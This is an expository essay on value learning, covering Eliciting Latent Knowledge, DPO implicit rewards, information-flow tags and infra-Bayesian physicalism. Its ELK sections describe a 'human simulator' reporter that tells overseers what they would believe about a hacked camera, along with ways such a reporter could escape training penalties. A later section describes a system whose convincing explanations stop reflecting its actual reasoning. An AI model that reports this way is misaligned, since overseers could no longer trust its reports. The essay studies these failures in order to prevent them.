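Using a language model as the interviewer creates another difficulty. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with a language model, it becomes hard to tell a user's own views from the model's suggestions that the user accepted. They make this criticism of plain-text methods, but it applies equally to an interview in which GPT-4 asks the questions and writes the card. A satisfied participant may have discovered what matters to them or may just have liked the wording. Klingefjord and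 colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the stories. They had not yet shown that people prefer a chatbot trained on the graph, and a year later Edelman and colleagues still described thick models as "mostly theoretical".

### The translator and the simulator

An interview can reveal what someone thinks about a situation they understand, but a powerful machine may have important information that the person lacks. The story of the diamond and the hacked camera comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which is about how to train a machine to report such information.

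Their machine has a predictor, which takes the camera's view and a plan of action and forecasts what the camera will show next. If the forecast accounts for a thief tampering with the camera, the predictor must contain information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label correctly.

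Two very different reporters would do perfectly on this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, as the ontology translation τ is meant to do. The human simulator works out what a person would say after watching the video. Both take an internal state and a question and return an answer, so they have the same type. Their answers agree whenever the person understands what is going on.

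Suppose the person in the two-room example tells the rooms apart by signs on the walls. The robot's predictor records a distance of 5.2 metres, and both reporters answer "room B". Then somebody swaps the signs. The translator still answers "room B", because 5.2 metres is beyond the doorway, but the simulator answers "room A", because the person would say that after reading the sign. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the simulator has an advantage in training, because it reproduces them.

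The simulator resembles the degenerate solution "they want whatever they do". In both cases the machine copies what people do and presents the copy as what they were trying to express. Christiano and colleagues look for a feature of the reporter's construction that would identify the simulator, so that training could penalise it.

They judge each idea by its worst case. One side proposes a penalty, and the other describes a possible world, however unlikely, in which training would still produce the simulator. They assume that the person and the predictor both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what.

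### Penalties for complexity and computation

Penalising complexity favours the translator over the simulator only when the machine's model of the world is simple enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, so its size depends only on the person. The translator only needs to define a few human concepts in the machine's terms, but those definitions get longer as the machine's model gets more detailed. Suppose that simulating the person takes 1,000 lines of code. If the robot stores a distance, translation takes one line. If it stores the position of every atom in the building, the translator needs to specify which arrangements of atoms are people, floors and walls. This might take 10,000 lines, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

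A penalty on computing time can favor the translator, because the simulator has to reason through the person's whole network to answer a single question, whereas the translator can look up an answer that the predictor has already worked out. But the same difficulty returns if the person's reasoning is fairly easy to simulate and the predictor is enormous. With ten trillion variables to consult, looking up the answer may take longer than imitating a person's guess. Christiano and colleagues think that training questions which require very difficult reasoning might restore the translator's advantage, but people would have to be able to label those questions, and the translator would have to answer them with less computation than the simulator. For example, nobody can infer the contents of an encrypted message, so neither reporter could answer a question about it.

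### A penalty for what the reporter reads

Another idea is to penalise the reporter for relying on the predictor's final steps. The predictor has to compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute what the camera will show. The translator needs only the first result, but the simulator needs the finished video to determine what the person will see. Training could therefore penalise the reporter for its own computation and for all the computation the predictor used to produce what the reporter reads.

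The counterexample involves a careful thief who first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, the predictor can establish that the person will believe the diamond is safe, but it needs more computation to establish whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that the person will think so will finish early and use less computation. If this shortcut ever saves time during training, training may select it.

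Christiano and colleagues also tried penalising reporters that work with many predictors. A translator produces nonsense when attached to a predictor other than its own, whereas the simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. But a simulator could escape the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. The description takes little space if the predictor is large but simple to describe, like a simulation of many atoms that all obey the same laws.

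A final penalty compares answers across cases. A simulator might report tampering in one video but miss it in an almost identical one where the evidence is slightly less visible, and this inconsistency would look suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter whose answers are chosen to look consistent to human checkers. Choosing them takes an amount of effort that depends mostly on the checkers, not on the size of the predictor, so it may again take less effort than translating. Christiano and colleagues consider this last argument far from conclusive.

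### What became of the problem

None of these penalties solves the problem in the worst case, but some might work in practice, and several make the simulator's task harder. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

Some critics doubt that any method could guarantee correct answers in unfamiliar cases without information about people's values. For example, a surgical robot might plan to turn someone's dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy but would starve, because its body couldn't use ordinary food. The same change would leave a diamond as good as before. A reporter that has learned "healthy" and "safe" from simple cases has to classify the change as disastrous for the dog and harmless to the diamond, and the difference seems to depend on what people want from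 dogs and diamonds.

One reply is that the reporter can answer "unclear" in such cases and the machine can choose plans that avoid them. Christiano and colleagues similarly ask for correct answers only to questions that would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. They think there is a good chance this is enough, because in a future that is going well, nobody should have to wonder whether people are still alive and healthy.

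*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one researcher's view of more recent work at the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report. The centre now concentrates on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, without relying on samples of that behaviour. The workings of a finished network could in principle be impossible to discover by any feasible inspection, so the centre plans to monitor training and record each structure as it forms.

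A related idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, would detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as a picture from a hacked camera. According to the researcher, nobody has stated this idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner". The plan also requires a target to align the network to. The researcher gives the target's type signature as a function from a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, to goodness scores. He considers finding such a function the most neglected part of the centre's agenda. The type describes the missing function, but every reward function in the two rooms that scores states already has this type.

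### Translating and predicting in either order

*REPL's and ELK*, an online post, proposes a different constraint on the translator. (A REPL, or read-eval-print loop, is a program that repeatedly reads an input, works out a result and prints it.) Suppose that F translates the machine's states into the person's. The machine could predict what happens next and then translate the result. Or it could translate the present state first and let the person predict what happens next. The post requires both routes to end in the same place:

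F(predict_machine(s, o_machine)) = predict_human(F(s), o_human)

Here s is the machine's present state, and the two observations, o_machine and o_human, come from the same events. Mathematicians say that a diagram of these routes commutes. If the routes end in human states h₁ and h₂, training would minimise

distance(h₁, h₂) + |U(h₁) − U(h₂)|

where U is the person's utility function.

This constraint rules out a translation that turns every distance into "room B", which the type of τ allows. When the robot's record changes from 2 metres to 6, that translation gives "room B" both times, while a person who thinks they are in B and walks through the door expects to be in A. A translation that swaps A and B would pass if walking were the only evidence, but it fails once the person can see the bed in room B.

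Two commenters thought the proposal assumed the hard part was already solved, because it takes "the state according to the human" as given. One of them added that real people couldn't provide the second route's predictions, because they would need to read a full description of the machine's state in terms they understand, which is what the translation is supposed to provide. The designers would have to train a model of a person to make the predictions instead.

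According to the post, the constraint escapes the known counterexamples, but the human simulator seems to satisfy it. Suppose the thief has taken the diamond, the screen still shows it, and the machine keeps track of what the person has seen.

| Translation of the present state | Predict, then translate | Translate, then let the person predict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator: "gone" | "Gone" | "It was gone, but I can see it, so it must be back" |
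| Human simulator: "safe" | "Safe" | "Safe" |

The simulator passes because it always returns the person's current belief, and the person's next belief follows from that belief and what they see. The direct translator fails if the person trusts the screen, and the utility term increases the translator's penalty. If the person would instead conclude that someone had hacked the camera, both pass, so the constraint doesn't distinguish them.

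Asked for a concrete example, the author described an experiment in progress that uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. The simulated human sees blurred five-by-five blocks of cells, and the machine sees three-by-three blocks. The experiment would measure whether the translation gives the human beliefs that better predict what the human will see. Better predictions would be useful evidence that the method can learn a translation at all, but they wouldn't address the hacked camera, where a false belief predicts the screen perfectly.

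### Tags for where a reward came from

The penalties are meant to detect how a reporter reaches its answers. Some programming languages directly control how a program reaches its outputs, using information-flow types. Each piece of data carries a tag such as "secret" or "public", and anything a program computes from secret data becomes secret too. The type checker rejects a program that would send a secret to a public output. A designer could tag a person's policy in the same way and forbid the machine to compute rewards from it. The example that follows illustrates this idea and is not a published method of value learning.

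The rule excludes R_π and −R_π, because a program that builds either of them has to consult π. But it also excludes all learning from behaviour. If no information may flow from the policy to the reward, then a learner L must satisfy

L(π) = L(π′) for every pair of policies π and π′

The machine must return the same reward function for someone who always moves and someone who settles in room B. It could return the zero function, which requires no information about anybody. So the constraint still allows the indifferent pair unless the designer also forbids the machine to build the planner from the policy.

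Programs that protect secrets need exceptions as well. A login page has to reveal whether a password is right, even though the answer depends on the stored password. The designer could make a similar exception for value learning by writing a list of possible reward functions before the machine sees any behaviour. The machine could then use behaviour to choose from the list but not to add to it. The list could include "likes moving", so the machine could still learn that someone who paces for exercise likes moving. It couldn't copy an arbitrary policy into a new reward function and treat the result as something the person wants.

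The length of the list determines how much protection this gives. If behaviour can supply k bits towards the choice, the machine can return at most 2ᵏ different reward functions. Suppose people's true reward functions take 100 bits to describe and their policies take 300, as in the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no choices. A list of 2²⁰⁰ reward functions has room for all the true ones, but it can contain R_π for at most one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the possible policies. In practice nobody knows these lengths. A list that long would also include many reward functions that are wrong about the person but short enough to fit, such as "in B, except when the phone rings".

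Tags could also distinguish kinds of behaviour. A machine might tag every answer a user gives after the machine has made a suggestion, and not treat those answers as independent evidence of what the user values. This would partly address Edelman and colleagues' worry about people who accept whatever a model proposes. Their suggestion that a value should come from a real moral struggle is also a rule about where values come from, although they don't express it in terms of information flow.

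The designer of any such rule has to decide which origins count. A tag can record that a woman lit a cigarette at noon and told an interviewer at six that she wished she hadn't. The designer still has to write into the rule a normative assumption about whether the machine should learn her values from what she did or from what she said.

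## Do such constraints depend on one learning framework?

A rule about tags affects only programs that attach tags to their data, so it would not constrain a value learner built without them. A similar worry applies to other type-level constraints and came up in an online discussion in 2022.

One commenter asked whether anything like a type argument could rule out the model of people on which "whatever they do, that's what they want". This useless model has the same input and output types as a good one, but a machine would learn the two in very different ways. The commenter therefore suggested tracking types through a complete specification of value learning, but doubted that this would be much use, because the argument would depend too heavily on one program to show that no other type would count as a solution.

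The respondent said types wouldn't help because the sets of possible planners and rewards are far too large. They looked instead to cognitive science for a better account of how people plan, or to a better translation between the machine's concepts and ours. They also thought Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem was rather silly, and said they had spent two years putting off writing a paper on how to get around it.

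The reply is right about broad types like S × A → ℝ, but not about narrower ones. If cognitive scientists worked out how people plan, a designer would use the discovery to shrink the set of planners, and could write down the smaller set as a refinement type.

The commenter's doubt is harder to answer. Many constraints don't depend on a particular program. For example, Skalse and Abate's theorems about assumed planners hold for any algorithm that makes the same assumption. But the theorems do depend on a framework in which a person has a policy, a planner and a separate reward function. In another framework, a constraint may be impossible to state because the thing it restricts doesn't exist there, or it may no longer exclude anything.

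### One constraint in four frameworks

The rule that rewards may depend only on outcomes is a good test. In inverse reinforcement learning, it excludes R_π if the planner is known and the state doesn't record the last action. In the other three frameworks, a person or program gives a language model a prompt, and the model writes an answer.

| Framework | What the machine learns from | Where the reward is | What could count as the outcome |
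|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A person's behaviour | In a separate function of states | The room the person ends up in |
| Explicit reward model | Choices between two answers | In a separate function of the prompt and the answer | The final result, or the whole text |
| Direct preference optimisation | The same choices | In the machine's own policy | The same |
| Language model asked in words | Human writing | In the reply to a question | Whatever the question mentions |

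An explicit reward model is a language model with an extra part that turns its internal summary of a prompt and an answer into a number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the loss that training reduces as

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

averaged over all the comparisons. Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the evaluator chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ converts a difference in reward into a probability.

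If the state is the text so far, the outcome of writing an answer is the whole text, which records every choice of word. The constraint then excludes nothing, as happened in the two rooms once the state included the last action.

A designer could specify that only the final number in a maths solution counts as the outcome. Suppose two solutions both end in 7, but one is sound and the other contains two mistakes that cancel out. The reward model has to score them equally, so it predicts that evaluators will choose each one half the time. If they actually choose the sound one 90% of the time, the average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a model that can score the steps. The developers would see from the higher loss that the constraint doesn't fit these evaluators.

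This version of the constraint also stops evaluators' tendency to pick longer answers from affecting the scores of two answers that end in the same number. But it also stops the model from representing a preference for clear explanations, and a letter of condolence has no final number to score.

### When the policy is the reward

In direct preference optimisation, developers adjust the language model itself until its probabilities fit people's choices, without training a separate reward model. Razin and colleagues call the result an implicit reward model and credit the idea to Rafailov and colleagues (2023).

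The idea comes from a common way of training a language model against a reward. Developers look for the policy π that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for departing from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the model they started with. The size of the penalty depends on a number β. (This β is not the one that measured how reliably a person chooses. It plays the same part as λ in Cao and colleagues' formula.) The best policy is

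π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can rearrange this to get the reward from the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. The formula works for any policy as long as the reference gives every answer a nonzero probability. Every language model therefore has a reward function for which it is already the best possible policy.

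We can still state the rule about outcomes here, but as a rule about the model's behaviour. If all solutions that end in 7 must have the same reward, the ratio of π to π_ref must be the same for all of them. Suppose the reference model reaches 7 by a short route 30% of the time and by a long route 10% of the time, and gives the wrong answer, 8, 60% of the time. Training may raise the total for 7 from 40% to 80%, but the two routes must stay in the same proportion, at 60% and 20%, so training cannot change the model's relative preference between them.

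The stricter rule against computing a reward from a policy would exclude every reward here, including the right one. The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation has almost the same formula as λ log π, the smoothed version of R_π that fits anybody's behaviour. But λ log π is useless because its policy is the behaviour we are trying to explain, while in direct preference optimisation the policy is the machine's, and developers have fitted it to people's choices. If someone compares an hour in each room and picks B 80% of the time, a machine that started out indifferent will end up choosing B with probability 0.8. With β = 1, its implicit reward is higher for B than for A by ln 4, or about 1.39, as in an explicit reward model. So the commenter was right that a useless reward and a useful one can have the same form and differ only in how the machine learned them.

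The implicit reward also depends on the reference model. Suppose a machine moves between the rooms 96% of the time, after starting from a reference model that moved 99% of the time. With β = 1, its implicit reward is ln(0.96/0.99), or about −0.03, for moving and ln(0.04/0.01), or about 1.39, for staying. Staying has the higher reward, although the machine nearly always moves. Without the reference model, the formula gives about −0.04 for moving and −3.2 for staying, so moving has the higher reward.

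Razin and colleagues found a case of this gap between what a model does and what its implicit reward scores highly. They trained a small language model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Its implicit reward distinguished correct cycles from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. But when asked to produce a cycle, the model never got one right. They also proved that the implicit reward can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ even if training multiplies the probability of a correct answer by no more than exp(δ/β). With β = 1 and a margin of 1.39, a model that used to find the answer once in a billion tries could achieve this margin while finding it at most about four times in a billion.

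### Same type, same data, different rewards

Explicit and implicit reward models have the same type, since both turn a prompt and an answer into a number. Developers can train them from the same language model, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. If the type and the data determined what a model learns, the two should rate new answers the same way.

They often don't. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models from six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, then tested how well the reward models ranked answers they hadn't seen. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones when the researchers paraphrased the answers or translated them into another language, but about as well or better when the researchers switched to maths or code.

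The proposed explanation is that implicit models rely more on the exact words. An explicit model scores its internal summary of an answer, which may be similar for two answers that mean the same thing. An implicit model scores an answer by the probability of its exact wording, so training that raises the reward for "The person is in room B" may leave the reward for "They're in B" unchanged or even lower it.

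A designer could require answers with the same meaning to get the same reward. We can state this constraint for both kinds of model, but it would probably change the implicit models more, because they depend more on wording. These experiments measured only how accurately each model ranked answers, so they don't show how far either kind is from meeting the constraint. They do show that changing how the reward is computed can affect this accuracy even when the reward's type stays the same.

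### Asking in words

Another option is to ask a language model whether an answer is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about explicit reward models also hold for this method.

The designer can write "Judge only the outcome" in the question, but no type check can make the model follow that instruction. If the question describes how the person got to room B, that description may affect the reply. A safer method is to leave the description out and ask only, "The person ended the hour in room B. Is that what they wanted?" This does restrict the input, but it also hides useful clues, such as the person leaving B as soon as they arrive.

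"To keep moving" is a grammatical but useless answer to the question of what the pacing person wants. A language model might give a better answer because it has learned from a lot of writing in which people discuss each other's motives. The normative assumptions would then come from that writing, not from the form of the question.

The words in a constraint can also change meaning. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes an AI system that learned to value transparency when this meant explaining its reasoning clearly. Later, the system becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparency" could now mean giving clear explanations or giving accurate ones, and the training never distinguished between the two. The word "outcome" could become ambiguous in the same way. If a system earns a user's trust and the user then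 agrees to everything it suggests, that trust could count as part of the outcome or as part of how the system brought it about.

### A framework with its own view of values

In these frameworks, the designer chooses whether to add a constraint. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of ideal agents, came with a constraint on values that its inventors hadn't wanted. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the theory in late 2021, and Kosoy explained it in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022).

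Most theories of ideal agents define an agent's values over what it observes and does. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) points out that, under such theories, two agents with different sensors have reward functions of different types, which makes it hard to define what it means for them to want the same thing. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, values are about which computations the universe runs. For example, saying that a person is in room B means that the universe runs the computation of how their brain responds to room B. Every agent's values take the same kind of input, so comparing a person's values with a machine's causes no type error, but someone still has to describe what the person wants in terms of computations.

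Let Γ be a set of possible answer sheets for every computation we care about. On one sheet 7 × 9 is 63, and on another it is 16. For any history of the physical world, let α be the set of sheets consistent with that history. If every sheet in α gives the same answer for 7 × 9, the universe has run that computation. If they differ, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer. The agent's loss function, which measures how bad things are, has the type

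L: {(γ, α) : γ ∈ α} → ℝ

where γ is the sheet with the true answers.

In the original version, an agent could be sure that the universe runs a certain computation, but never that it doesn't. A closer look might always reveal some small detail of the world that depends on it. The agent also judges each plan by the worst case that its beliefs allow. As a result, it acts as if its loss function were

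L*(γ, α) = max L(γ, α′), over every α′ that contains γ and lies within α

A smaller α means the universe runs at least as many computations. In the two-room example, suppose the only possible experiences are being in A and being in B, and the person hates A so much that they would rather experience nothing.

| Experiences that occur | The person's loss | The loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
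| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Only A | 10 | 10 |
| Only B | 0 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

An agent with this person's loss function can't prefer nothing over A, because it can't rule out that the experience of A occurs anyway. It also can't distinguish the person's favourite situation, only B, from a mixture of A and B.

The general rule, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, is that running more computations never makes the universe worse. A selfish agent must therefore regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and can never object to extra copies of itself. Kosoy and Appel found this odd, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They suggested that people may not be perfect physicalists, or that something may be wrong with the theory. They also argued that a machine with a user's loss function would still do nearly the right thing in most situations, since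 it would err mainly when choosing between destroying everything and something even worse. One of the theory's developers later called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

This principle comes from the theory's treatment of beliefs, not from the type of the loss function. The person's own losses in the table have the right type, but the treatment of beliefs replaces them. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle without changing the type. It alters the step that works out which computations a physical history involves, so that the agent starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the evidence allows. The agent can then believe that nobody experiences A, and "neither" can keep its loss of 5. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021, but they expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

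One critic argued more generally that values may not carry over between frameworks, because the utility function that makes an agent behave well depends on how the agent makes decisions. The right numbers for an agent that plans for the worst may look strange to us. Suppose a person values being in room B at 1, standing in the doorway at 0.4 and being in room A at 0. A lift goes to one of the rooms, but nobody knows the odds. The person treats the odds as even, so they value the lift at 0.5 and take it. A machine that plans for the worst values the lift at 0 and keeps the person in the doorway. A designer could make it take the lift by raising the value of A to 0.5. But if the lift broke down, the machine would send the person to A, although they would rather stay in the doorway.

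Another commenter replied that if a machine has made good progress in learning our values, its utility function should make sense to us. This could be true if the machine stores the person's values separately from its own way of making decisions. If it has only the adjusted numbers, people can't check them by judging whether they look right.

### Arguments about every learner

An argument is independent of any one framework only if it proves something about every learner with a given property. Some negative arguments already do this. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to any learner given only a person's policy, and the room-swapping argument applies to any program that treats the rooms' names as interchangeable.

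Spizzirri makes a much broader negative claim about every system that optimises towards a formal representation of values. This includes reward models trained on human feedback, written principles, inverse reinforcement learning, and assistance games, in which a machine treats a person's utility function as an unknown to estimate. His argument has three premises:

1. Facts about what people do can't establish what ought to happen.
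2. Values such as liberty and mercy have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued.
3. Any fixed description of values will eventually misfit a world that the system itself has changed.

He adds that the usual remedies interfere with each other. For instance, a designer could assign weights to conflicting values, but couldn't determine the right weights from facts about behaviour.

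The second premise applies directly to types. In all four frameworks the reward is a single number, so any two options must be either ranked or equal. If someone values the quiet of room B and the company in room A, and thinks that neither outweighs or equals the other, no real-valued function can represent those values. Spizzirri calls the assumption that values form a utility function a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice, and in these frameworks that assumption is part of the reward's type.

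A designer could instead have the model return several numbers, one for quiet and one for company. Spizzirri replies that the machine still has to choose one action, so it needs weights, an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, or a person to ask every time. People have to choose too, so this part of his argument applies to anyone who acts, not only to machines with formal values. He argues only that these methods can't by themselves keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations, and he accepts that they have great practical value. A constraint could still exclude useless answers in the setting it was designed for.

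A positive argument would show that every learner with some property avoids the useless answer. One simple argument follows from the earlier idea of listing the possible rewards in advance. If the list contains N reward functions, the learner can't return R_π for more than N different policies, whether it learns from behaviour, comparisons or words.

This proves very little about large models. The largest model in Razin and colleagues' experiments has 8 billion parameters, which can hold 128 billion bits at 16 bits each. Someone who makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices a day for 80 years makes about 29 million choices, so the model has room to record every choice from more than 4,000 such lives. The limit for this model therefore doesn't rule out a copy of anyone's behaviour.

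A different kind of positive argument would show that all sufficiently capable learners end up using the same framework. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* speculates that AI systems may eventually behave like physicalist agents. Its evidence is that the theory was meant to stop agents from giving special importance to their own sensors, and turned out to address several other problems. This is a good reason to study the theory, but it is little evidence about what training does to a neural network. It also leaves open which version the systems would converge on, and agents would differ greatly depending on whether their version requires them to regard death as the worst outcome.

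### When the framework is known

Whether such constraints depend on one learning framework may not matter to someone building a particular machine, who already knows which framework it uses. A developer who trains a reward model on maths problems, for example, only needs to know what the constraint excludes there. Similarly, checking a program's types is useful even though the check doesn't cover programs in other languages. The commenter, however, wanted an argument that could also rule out other people's proposals.

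The constraint sometimes carries over to the next stage of training. Suppose the developer trains a language model with a reward model that scores only final numbers, and applies the usual penalty for departing from the reference. Both routes to 7 have the same reward, so ideal training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the short route stays three times as common as the long one. The language model then satisfies the direct preference optimisation version of the constraint.

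Developers often train a model in several stages. If the next stage uses direct preference optimisation on comparisons by evaluators who like long solutions, the long route may become the more common one. This could break the constraint without anyone deciding to drop it, even though the reward model from the first stage would still satisfy it. So knowing the framework is enough only if someone rechecks the constraint at each stage.

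The frameworks may also change. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features by hand, until much larger networks with few hand-designed parts did better. Some people who are sympathetic to value learning expect a similar change there. Designers would then know exactly how they had trained a network but find no separate planner or reward function in it to constrain. They could still control what data the network receives, for example by including the room a person was in at the end of each hour but not how they got there.
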